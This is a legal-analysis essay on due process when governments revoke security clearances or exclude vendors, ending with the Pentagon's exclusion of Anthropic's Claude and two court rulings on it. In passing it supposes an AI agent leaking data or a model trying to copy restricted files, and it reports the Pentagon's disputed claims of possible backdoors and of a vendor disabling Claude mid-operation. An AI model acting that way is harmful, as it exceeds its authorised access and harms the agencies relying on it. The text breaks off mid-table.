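The Board expects judges to follow its rulings on the law, such as who has to prove what, but it has repeatedly held that one hearing judge's decision binds neither the other judges nor the Board. If an employee cites a case in which somebody with the same debts kept a clearance, the judge may find it persuasive or disregard it. The legal tests are therefore uniform, but judges can still weigh the facts differently.

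Service members and civilian employees have fewer past decisions to cite. ClearanceJobs' *DoD Makes Significant Changes to Security Clearance Due Process Procedures* (2025) notes that their appeals boards do not publish decisions. In 1995 the Pentagon's personnel security research center, PERSEREC, recommended that each board have a permanent president, partly to keep its decisions consistent over time. The U.S. Army's *Personnel Security Appeals Board (PSAB)* describes a chairman who sits with two members drawn from a pool and rotated monthly, so two of the three people deciding a case may have had no part in deciding a similar one a few months earlier.

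Two people who lose their clearances for the same reason can face different consequences. GAO found that an agency might reassign one employee and dismiss another, depending on its needs and the manager's discretion. Most of the offices GAO examined could not readily say what had happened to the people who lost their clearances.

### When one agency will not rely on another

Executive Order 12968 requires agencies to accept each other's investigations and clearance decisions, a practice called reciprocity. An agency may refuse if it has "substantial information" that the employee may not meet the standards. This exception is sensible because the second agency may know something the first did not, but it also lets an agency with a stricter view of the same facts decide the case again. GAO's 2014 review, which concentrated on revocation, did not measure how often that happens.

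Reciprocity also depends on agencies reaching decisions and sharing them. In 2014 the Department of Defense Inspector General found that four defense intelligence agencies had avoided formally adjudicating cases of contractors' employees involved in misconduct. The agencies also failed to share some security information, and two of the main databases did not connect properly. A person under suspicion could therefore move to another agency with no adverse decision on record. The Inspector General wanted cases to continue after the person's access ended, and the responsible undersecretary agreed. Yet the contractor rules still normally stop a case when the employee no longer needs a clearance. GAO found that an employee at Homeland Security could end the process by resigning.

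A single forum would probably make clearance decisions more consistent, though not immediately, because a common rule would take a body of decisions to develop. A lawyer quoted in Federal Times' *DoD plan will streamline contractor security clearance appeals* (2021) expected Cohen's order to strengthen reciprocity but not to produce a common rule right away.

### How much does *Egan* put beyond review?

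*Webster v. Doe* allowed constitutional claims over a dismissal but left lower courts to decide whether someone can bring such a claim over the clearance itself.

Courts have also disagreed about whether *Egan* limits their jurisdiction. In the April 2026 case of the man who said officials had stalled his clearance, HCAMag's *Court blocks federal employee's retaliation claim over stalled security clearance* reports that the US immigration agency withdrew his job offer after he had waited a year. The trial judge ruled that the court lacked jurisdiction. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, also ruled against him, but Bloomberg Law reports that it called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit". The distinction didn't change the outcome for him, but it could in other cases, because a court without jurisdiction must dismiss a claim even if the government never objects, while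 the government can usually waive other defenses.

The government argues more broadly that courts cannot review a clearance decision even for constitutional violations. It relies on *Lee v. Garland* (2024), in which the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an FBI agent's constitutional challenge to the loss of his clearance. *Judicial Constraint of President's Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*, an essay published by The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, objects that *Egan* was a narrow dispute about a statute. That is correct about what the Court had to decide, but Justice Blackmun also rested his opinion on the president's constitutional authority over secrets, which gives the government some basis for a wider reading.

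The dispute became more pressing in 2025, when President Trump's administration withdrew clearances from political opponents and from lawyers who had acted against it. PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* reports that in August alone the administration announced that it was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former national security officials. In August 2026, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said he would sue to recover his clearance, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

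The most developed individual case concerns Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) granted him a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues. The court described the loss of his clearance as retribution for his work, carried out "without any of the process that is afforded to others". The government had not meaningfully disputed that it denied him the usual procedure because of his past clients.

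Zaid's claim is stronger than Thomas Egan's because a judge can decide it by asking why officials abandoned the normal procedure, without predicting whether Zaid would keep a secret. In its appeal, the government argued that courts lack standards for evaluating judgments about trustworthiness, even when someone frames the challenge as constitutional, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*. The government obeyed the injunction in the meantime, but Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* that it had left open the possibility of revoking the clearance again for new reasons. The appeals court in Washington heard the case on May 14, 2026. In June, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization that filed a brief supporting Zaid, still listed the case as undecided.

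On the same day, the court heard appeals involving the law firms Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey. Executive orders had suspended their lawyers' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and required government contractors to disclose any dealings with them. Trial judges had struck the orders down. The Justice Department said in March 2026 that it would drop its appeals, then reversed that decision within 24 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.

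Paul Clement, representing the firms, argued that the president had bypassed the careful analysis that normally precedes a clearance decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). Curriden's *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, argued that courts could not review an order denying clearances even if it targeted all Catholics or all Hispanics. The Supreme Court had said in *Cafeteria Workers* that the government could not exclude someone from a naval base for openly discriminatory reasons. If Kambli is right, a person who loses a clearance for such a reason could not challenge the decision in court.

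### What discretion can excuse

Officials can reasonably defend some variation, because clearance decisions concern the whole person and no two people have the same history. If two engineers skip the same security check, but one reports it the next morning and the other hides it for a year, they should probably get different results, and a rule that forced the same result on both would be less fair.

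Careful judges may also disagree about how much doubt remains in a close case. Some disagreement is unavoidable when decisions rely on judgment, but it becomes harder to defend if the result depends mainly on which judge hears the case.

It is hard to tell from finished cases whether the outcome depends on the judge, because someone defending the system can always point to some other difference between the files. A better test would have several judges decide the same file separately. If they disagreed, differences between contractors could not explain it. Ordinary practice doesn't produce this comparison, since a single judge hears each contractor's case.

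Individual differences do not justify unequal procedures. A soldier's character has no bearing on whether the soldier should be able to question an accuser. The stakes might, and the Pentagon's 1994 argument about lost jobs fits the *Mathews* test. But that argument depends on what the person stands to lose. It would justify more protection for a civil servant facing dismissal than for a contractor's employee who could easily transfer, whereas the existing tracks sort people by employer. Individual differences also do not explain why a lawyer should lose the usual procedure because of the clients he represented.

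### What a procedure for models could inherit

Individual differences are a weaker defense of inconsistent clearance decisions for AI models than for people. Copies of one model version differ only in how agencies deploy them, and several reviewers can examine the same logs independently. One agency might reasonably keep a model for summarizing public documents while another withdraws it from a classified network. If both use it for the same work with the same setup but decide differently, they should be able to identify the fact that explains why.

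A procedure for models could easily reproduce the split between contractors and government staff. A vendor with its own Pentagon contract might receive reasons and a chance to respond, while a vendor whose model reaches the same office through a cloud host receives neither, even if the model and the evidence are identical. For a model with freely downloadable weights, there may be no contracting vendor to notify.

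Indefinite suspension is a particular danger because a model is easy to turn off. An agency could disable it "pending review", buy a replacement and never finish the review, leaving the vendor much like the 11,500 people in GAO's 1992 report. The agency might also let the team that tested the model and wrote the incident report decide the vendor's appeal. The 1995 executive order forbids that arrangement for people, but DCSA ran a program that way for more than a year.

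Incomplete records would make these problems difficult to detect. If agencies count only formal revocations, they will miss canceled credentials, expired contracts and model versions that a host quietly drops from its list. These cases are similar to those of employees who resign before a decision. Nobody could then calculate how often agencies withdraw models or tell whether they treat some vendors more harshly than others.

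Reciprocity could fail in two ways. Other agencies might copy a ban that resulted from one agency's badly written prompts. They might also never hear of a defect in the model's weights, because the agency that found it stopped using the model without recording a finding.

Officials could also skip the procedure because they dislike what a vendor says in public or the conditions it attaches to its product. They could describe the decision as a prediction about security, as the government did with Zaid and the law firms, and cite *Egan* to oppose any review, even if the model had never handled classified information.

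## What is a vendor owed before its product is excluded?

*Egan* starts from the premise that nobody has a right to a security clearance. Nobody has a right to a government contract either, but courts often give more help to a company excluded from contracts than to a person who loses a clearance. The company must first identify something it has lost that the Constitution protects. A court may then ask whether the agency warned the company, showed it the unclassified evidence and considered its answer.

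### What a company can lose

The government can choose its suppliers much as a private buyer does, a freedom usually traced to *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940). If an agency compares two models and buys one, it has taken nothing from the other model's vendor.

An existing contract can be a form of property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university let a teacher's one-year contract end without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no property interest in a second year, because hoping for one did not give him a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. A vendor with a year left on its contract therefore has a better claim than one whose contract has just run out. But the claim covers only work the government has already promised, and an exclusion mainly takes away the chance to bid on future work. The judge in the Claude case did not need to decide whether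 Anthropic had a property interest.

Excluded companies usually rely on a doctrine called "stigma-plus" instead. They must show that the government both damaged their reputation and took away a legal right. The doctrine goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding sales to a named woman. The posting disgraced her and took away her right to buy alcohol like everybody else, so the Constitution entitled her to notice and a hearing beforehand.

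A company can satisfy the "plus" part by showing either that the government automatically excluded it from some category of future contracts or that the stigma largely prevents it from carrying on its business. A dairy company showed the second in 1980. Nearly all its work was for the government, and officials had decided that it "lacked integrity", a finding they would probably have repeated whenever it bid.

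The drone maker DJI tried the same argument and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Like Hesai, DJI was on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". The listing automatically barred it from Pentagon contracts, but its lawyers mentioned this only in passing and argued that the stigma had crippled its business. DJI had lost two important customers, and several states had stopped their agencies from using its drones. It was still the market leader, however, and one witness before a US commission had put its share of the global consumer market at 90 percent. The court rejected the stigma argument and held that DJI had forfeited the argument about automatic exclusion. Four days later, the same court accepted the automatic-exclusion argument from Hesai, in an opinion also written by Garcia.

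An AI vendor with mostly private customers would probably fail the business test too, so its claim would depend on a formal ban. This gives agencies an awkward incentive to avoid formal bans, because they owe a vendor a chance to respond if they openly bar it but probably owe it nothing if they quietly stop choosing it, even if the vendor loses the same sales.

### What *Hesai* requires

The Pentagon first listed Hesai in January 2024, and the company sued in May. In October, with the lawsuit pending, the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued another with additional grounds and evidence. Garcia held that the Constitution requires a warning even though the statute behind the list does not expressly require one. Once the Pentagon has tentatively decided to list a company, it must tell the company, disclose the unclassified material it intends to rely on, and consider a reply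 before making the decision final.

The reply can be in writing, so Hesai is entitled to less process than the Air Force engineer got from DOHA, where he had a live hearing and could question witnesses.

These requirements come from *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). Two organizations had challenged the State Department's decision to designate them together as a foreign terrorist organization. The court found that the department had followed the statute but violated the Constitution. In a related 2010 case, the department let an organization submit evidence for its removal from the list but withheld the unclassified file until the decision was final. The court held this inadequate because the organization could not rebut material it had not seen.

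The same court extended the rule to business in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), holding that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order that prohibited its acquisition of four companies. Ralls had already bought the companies, so it had an ordinary property interest and did not need to prove stigma. An AI vendor that could establish a property interest in its contract might be able to claim the same access.

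In *Hesai*, the Pentagon argued that any mistake was harmless because the company had not said what evidence it would have submitted. Garcia answered that Hesai had also lost the chance to respond to the Pentagon's own evidence, and that the court could not presume a response would have made no difference. In *NCRI*, the judges had granted relief even though they had no reason to presume the organizations had anything persuasive to add. This approach is more generous to the excluded party than a clearance appeal, where a judge's decision can survive a proven factual error. The difference is defensible because a reviewer can estimate the effect of one wrong fact more easily than the effect of a response the party was not allowed to give.

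But the remedy was weak because the court sent the case back to the Pentagon without canceling the 2024 listing. The Pentagon had also already put Hesai on a new list in June 2026. An agency has less reason to give notice on time if the exclusion can continue while it fixes the procedure.

WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does laboratory work for drug developers, got more immediate relief by showing that the Pentagon had its facts wrong. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that on August 7, 2026, a trial judge in Washington temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing WuXi's listing. The Pentagon had justified the listing in one sentence, which alleged that WuXi was indirectly owned by a Chinese state body and indirectly affiliated with a defense agency and the army.

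The ownership claim relied on a web posting that seemed to show a state-owned enterprise holding 5.32 percent of WuXi. That figure was actually the percentage of an investment fund's portfolio held in WuXi stock, a stake worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 percent of the company. The claims of affiliation relied on records of clinical studies in which WuXi appeared only as an outside laboratory. One study took place at a military hospital, but the applicant was a European drug company.

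WuXi could probably have corrected these errors in a short letter. But customers ended, paused or redirected work within weeks of the listing. The judge left the Pentagon free to list WuXi again if it described the evidence accurately and explained why that evidence met the statute's definition.

### Evidence the vendor cannot see

The Pentagon's report on DJI had a section headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base". The Pentagon had blacked out every word below the heading in the version DJI received. The trial judge did not read the classified version, but upheld the finding based on other parts of the report and the government lawyers' arguments.

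The D.C. Circuit reversed that part of the ruling. Under the *Chenery* principle, from litigation in the 1940s, a court must judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The hidden reasons might have been unrelated to the facts the government's lawyers cited in court. When the case returns, the trial judge may read the classified material and may consider whether DJI or its lawyers can have some form of access.

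DJI did worse on the evidence it could see. The report stated that a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center" and that DJI benefited from the resulting subsidies and tax breaks. DJI's lawyers replied in their brief that the company had never received assistance through this status. The court gave the denial no weight because it came from lawyers and contradicted a reasonable reading of a news article in the file. If DJI had seen the article before the decision, it could have sent the Pentagon its accounts.

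An unclassified summary is most useful when it arrives early and concerns facts the company can check in its own records. The company can also argue that the alleged facts, even if true, do not meet the legal definition. But it cannot test the reliability of a source it cannot identify, or explain an incident the summary leaves out. The amount of detail matters too. WuXi learned what the accusation was from the Pentagon's one sentence, but it needed the underlying web posting to find the mistake about the percentage.

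A sentence saying only that a model "attempted to copy restricted files" would not be enough for the vendor to work out whether the weights or the deployer's setup caused the behavior. The vendor would also need to know the model version, the instructions the model was given and the tools it had available. An agency could often disclose these without revealing what was in the files.

Judges can read secret evidence that a company cannot, but they may not know enough about the business or the technology to notice an error. Sometimes the law requires them to review that evidence without the company's help. The statute on judicial review of one type of supply chain exclusion, published by FindLaw, guarantees the company the unclassified, nonprivileged record but forbids giving it the classified part. That seems to rule out the kind of access that DJI's lawyers may still obtain.

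### Four statutory routes

Statutes and regulations can give a company more procedure than the Constitution requires, but not less. Four sets of rules are especially relevant to AI vendors. Subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing, covers the suspension of contractors and their debarment, which is exclusion for a fixed period. Two supply chain statutes let agencies exclude suppliers that might endanger their systems. Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act governs the withdrawal of federal licenses.

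| | FAR subpart 9.4 | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | 5 U.S.C. 558(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Misconduct or other serious irregularities in a contractor's dealings | Risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate information technology, or extract data from it | Facts or conduct that may justify withdrawing a license |
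| Notice | Notice of suspension or proposed debarment, which already excludes the contractor | The statute requires none before exclusion | Notice of the recommendation and, as far as security allows, its basis | Written notice before proceedings begin |
| Time to answer | 30 days | None set | 30 days | No fixed period, but a chance to show or achieve compliance |
| Urgency exception | Unnecessary, because exclusion comes first | Unnecessary, because the statute requires no prior notice | Agency may act first and give notice afterwards | Willful conduct, or where public health, interest or safety requires it |
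| Decision-maker | Agency's suspending and debarring official | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | Agency head or a senior delegate | Licensing agency |
| Court | Usually a federal district court | Usually a federal district court, with possible limits when the agency withholds its reasons | Federal appeals court in Washington only | Depends on the licensing statute |

Mondaq's *A Long Overdue Update* explains that under the FAR, a suspension takes effect even if the contractor has had no chance to respond, whereas debarment, which usually lasts three years, comes after such a chance. But a proposal to debar also excludes the contractor immediately. Under the equivalent rules for federal grants, a proposal does not have this effect, and regulators chose to keep this difference, according to the Federal Register.

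The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025) records that some commenters objected to the change. They argued that a proposal should not immediately exclude anyone if the situation isn't serious enough for a suspension, especially when there was no conviction or civil judgment and the agency still had to establish the facts. This seems right, since an agency facing an emergency could suspend the vendor instead.

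A suspended contractor gets a fuller hearing afterwards if it raises a genuine dispute about important facts. It can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and confront anyone the agency presents. It gets no such hearing if the suspension rests on an indictment, or if the Justice Department advises that the hearing would harm related legal proceedings. The notice of suspension must describe the irregularities clearly enough for the contractor to respond, but it need not reveal the evidence.

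These rules may change, because regulators are rewriting the whole FAR. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, does not list the part on suspension and debarment among those covered by the first proposals in June 2026. Regulators plan 12 proposals in all, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

The two supply chain statutes treat vendors very differently. Under section 4713 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, an agency must ordinarily notify the vendor and hear its response before deciding. The agency must keep the notice confidential until it decides, which protects the vendor's reputation if the response succeeds. It must also review its exclusions every year, and it cannot exclude an otherwise qualified vendor solely because it is foreign-owned.

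The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* (section 3252) gives the vendor no opportunity to respond before its product is excluded. The Northern District of California suggested that this is because Congress expected most targets to be hostile foreign actors without due process rights. Instead, the official must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and explain this to congressional committees. That could discourage careless exclusions, but the committees may not know what the vendor would have said.

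In December 2024 Congress removed some of the statute's internal checks, including a joint recommendation by two senior officials based on an intelligence risk assessment. The Pentagon's regulations still required those steps in 2026. Both supply chain statutes apply to the Pentagon, so when it buys AI for a national security system, the vendor's right to notice may depend on which statute officials choose.

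Section 3252 also lets officials withhold their reasons. If they do, the vendor cannot challenge their action in a bid protest (a challenge to the award of a contract), either at GAO or in federal court. It is unclear whether the statute also blocks other kinds of lawsuit. Even if it does, a vendor could still try a constitutional claim, as the CIA technician did in *Webster v. Doe*.

The licensing rule in the U.S. Code is the only one of the four that expressly gives a company a chance to fix the problem before proceedings start. Federal law does not currently require a general license to sell an AI model. But the Administrative Procedure Act defines a license broadly enough to include approvals and other permissions, so a company might argue that a federal cloud authorization counts. Since that authorization belongs to the cloud service, the service's host would have a stronger claim to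 notice than the vendor of a model running on it.

### When the government can act first

The clearest reason to act without warning is that the target might move its assets. If the government warns a suspected terrorist group before freezing its bank accounts, the group can move the money first. In 1974, the Supreme Court allowed the seizure of a yacht without notice because its owner might otherwise have moved, hidden or destroyed it.

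The Pentagon made a similar argument about Hesai, saying that companies with advance notice might conceal their ownership or move assets into new entities. Garcia required a "particularized" explanation of why notifying Hesai would cause that problem, and the Pentagon had none. Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list, so it had known for months that the Pentagon was interested in it.

A vendor cannot reach a model running on an agency's own isolated system, so asset flight is a poor analogy for that case. The concern is more realistic if the vendor hosts the model and controls the logs, because it could alter or delete them. The agency might be able to deal with that by securing copies of the logs before it sends the notice.

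Danger during the delay can also justify acting before a hearing. Officials may seize diseased food first because somebody might eat it while they wait. If an AI agent is leaking data, the deployer should cancel its credentials immediately and investigate afterward. But the leak does not justify announcing a government-wide ban on the vendor the same day. Once the agent is off, the agency usually has time to hear from the vendor before deciding anything broader.

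Section 4713 comes close to this approach. In an urgent case, the agency can delay notice only as far as necessary. It must then notify the vendor as soon as practicable, promptly consider any response, and change the decision if appropriate. The agency has up to 60 days to carry out an urgent exclusion, twice as long as a vendor ordinarily gets to respond. An agency that used most of the 60 days would struggle to explain why it couldn't hear from the vendor first.

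### Would AI licenses create new rights?

Some proposals would require AI developers to get government approval before they train or release certain models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that such a system could give developers a protected interest in keeping their licenses.

Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they posted security for the damages claimed, regardless of fault. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to consider whether the driver was likely to be at fault. Mark and Scher infer that an AI company might be entitled to a hearing about its own fault, but they are unsure how *Bell* would apply if the regulator objected to a model's capabilities. This gap matters because a model could be too dangerous to release even if its developer had followed every rule.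 A hearing could still be valuable in that case, since the developer might show that the regulator had mismeasured the capability.

It is also unclear when the protected interest would begin. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognize an interest in a model that does not exist yet, although a company that has spent heavily on preparation might claim one. They advise lawmakers to specify at what stage the entitlement starts. They also suggest licenses that lapse unless renewed on time, so that the government does not create an indefinite entitlement.

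Expiry dates might help the government less than it expects. Under section 558(c), a license for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency is considering a timely and sufficient renewal application. Unless Congress made an exception, an AI company could keep its license past the expiry date by applying on time.

Mark and Scher also expect courts to let regulators withdraw a license before a full hearing in an emergency, because uncontrollable AI would be far more dangerous than diseased food. The size of the danger would matter, but *Hesai* suggests that a court would still want to know why the regulator could not wait for this company's answer about this model.

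## How did two courts judge the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude?

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in two courts because Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had invoked two statutes. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the exclusion under section 3252. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. The courts disagreed partly because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently, and partly because the judges drew different conclusions from much of the same evidence.

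### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

According to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

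Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor.

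Both sides also argued in public. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He did not suggest that the models were insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

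### Announcement first, paperwork afterwards

On Friday, February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and called the decision final. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day.

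Michael's memorandum assessing the risk is dated Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday, and Anthropic received notice of it on Wednesday, March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close".

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. The Pentagon sent the company the supporting material on March 19, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3.

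The courts had already ruled differently by then. Lin temporarily blocked the February announcements and the section 3252 designation on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

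### The San Francisco ruling

The Pentagon's entire written justification was Michael's four-page memorandum, which he finished after the two public announcements. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the Pentagon crossed the company's "redlines". He also warned that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden backdoors.

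The government did not rebut Anthropic's sworn evidence that it had no such control over deployed models, but its explanation changed. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were saying real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

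Michael's other evidence was also weak. He had accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role" in military operations, but later explained that he meant a December meeting where Anthropic had said the Pentagon could call in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage limits, though a general might reasonably dislike having to make that call.

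Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny, citing press accounts in the court record, identifies the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon's record did not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection.

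Lin held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The definition is limited to an "adversary", and she read it as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that if stubborn bargaining made a vendor an adversary, the statute would hardly limit the Secretary.

She also found two serious procedural errors. The Pentagon's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with the company he was assessing. He said a reorganization had given his office responsibility for AI risk assessments, but he did not claim that the Pentagon had amended the regulation or that the intelligence official was unavailable.

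The other error concerned less intrusive measures. Hegseth had said that none were reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which ones he had considered. He did not discuss any in his six identical letters to congressional committees, although the statute required him to. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement, with Anthropic's help. The government replied that this would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memorandum, and existing procurement rules already restricted the use of some subcontractors.

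### Retaliation and the missing hearing

To prove First Amendment retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same actions anyway.

Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written that the risk increased as the company became more hostile "through the press". Lin also found that the record contained no discussion of a supply chain risk from before the dispute became public.

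The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the same result even if the company had stayed silent. But in another filing, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have prevented that result.

She also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. After the designation, Michael kept negotiating, and officials discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work. This evidence is limited, since a government might need a product while distrusting its maker. It is harder to explain why Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat on Monday and told it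 on Wednesday that a deal was close.

Lin then applied *Hesai* and the *Mathews* test to the lack of a prior hearing. Anthropic knew from the threat on February 24 that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it had no chance to answer the technical accusations. She found no emergency that could excuse this. Concerns about future models were not urgent because the Pentagon decided when to deploy those models. Secrecy did not prevent a hearing either, since the government later filed its whole record publicly.

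Lin set aside the designation and ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. Unlike the D.C. Circuit in *Hesai*, she did not leave the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, because she had found the decision itself unlawful.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers. She also rejected one statutory claim against five agencies, including Veterans Affairs and NASA, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions. Veterans Affairs had suspended Claude only "until further guidance". Anthropic still won its constitutional claims against those agencies, but the statutory ruling suggests that an agency may avoid some kinds of review by making a suspension open-ended.

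### The Washington ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product for purposes that include denying its function. Katsas held that manipulation does not require a bad motive.

According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something. On the majority's reading, a vendor can be a supply chain risk even if it restricts its product openly and for good reasons. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

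Anthropic objected that it had no backdoor or remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using systems "trapped in amber". This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic changing a deployed model. It also partly answers Lin's point about testing, because a test might reveal that a new version refuses a military task but would not give the Pentagon a version that performs it.

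Even so, the argument is more speculative than it first appears. The two disputed restrictions were only contract terms, and the fear was that the company might build similar ones into later models. The Pentagon could decline to install such a model, although it might then have to keep using an old one. It is partly a matter of judgment whether this is a national security risk or an ordinary disadvantage of depending on a supplier, and the majority gave the Pentagon considerable deference on that question.

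The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make what it called "a clean break". He did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every major contractor, which would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty.

The judges agreed with Anthropic that its advocacy on AI safety was protected speech. But they held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation. The same three judges had taken a similar view in April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces their April order, in which they said that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the determination.

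On procedure, the majority held that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterward. Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had wrongly used section 4713's urgency exception to skip the advance notice the statute normally requires. The judges held that any such error was harmless because Anthropic had since received the supporting material, responded and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

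### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had joined the April order but dissented in September. She interpreted "manipulate" using the surrounding verbs, such as "sabotage", and the statute's legislative history. In her view, Congress meant to cover intentional subversion through deception, not a contractor that honestly enforced restrictions the government disliked. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic fell within the definition, but this is probably a slip, since she argued the opposite in her own words.

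Henderson also worried that any vendor replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being labeled a national security threat under the same statute.

The statute's text gives the majority some support, because Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which could mean that the others do not require malice. But Henderson's reading gives the statute a clearer limit. Software licenses commonly restrict what customers may do, so a definition that includes openly stated restrictions could cover a large share of the industry. The Secretary would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but this requirement offers vendors limited protection if courts review the findings as deferentially as the majority did.

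### Different statutes and different judgments

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252's narrower definition, so both rulings can be right about what a supply chain risk is under their respective statutes. The difference between the statutes does not explain the courts' other disagreements as easily.

| Issue | Lin on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority on section 4713 | Main source of the difference |
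|---|---|---|---|
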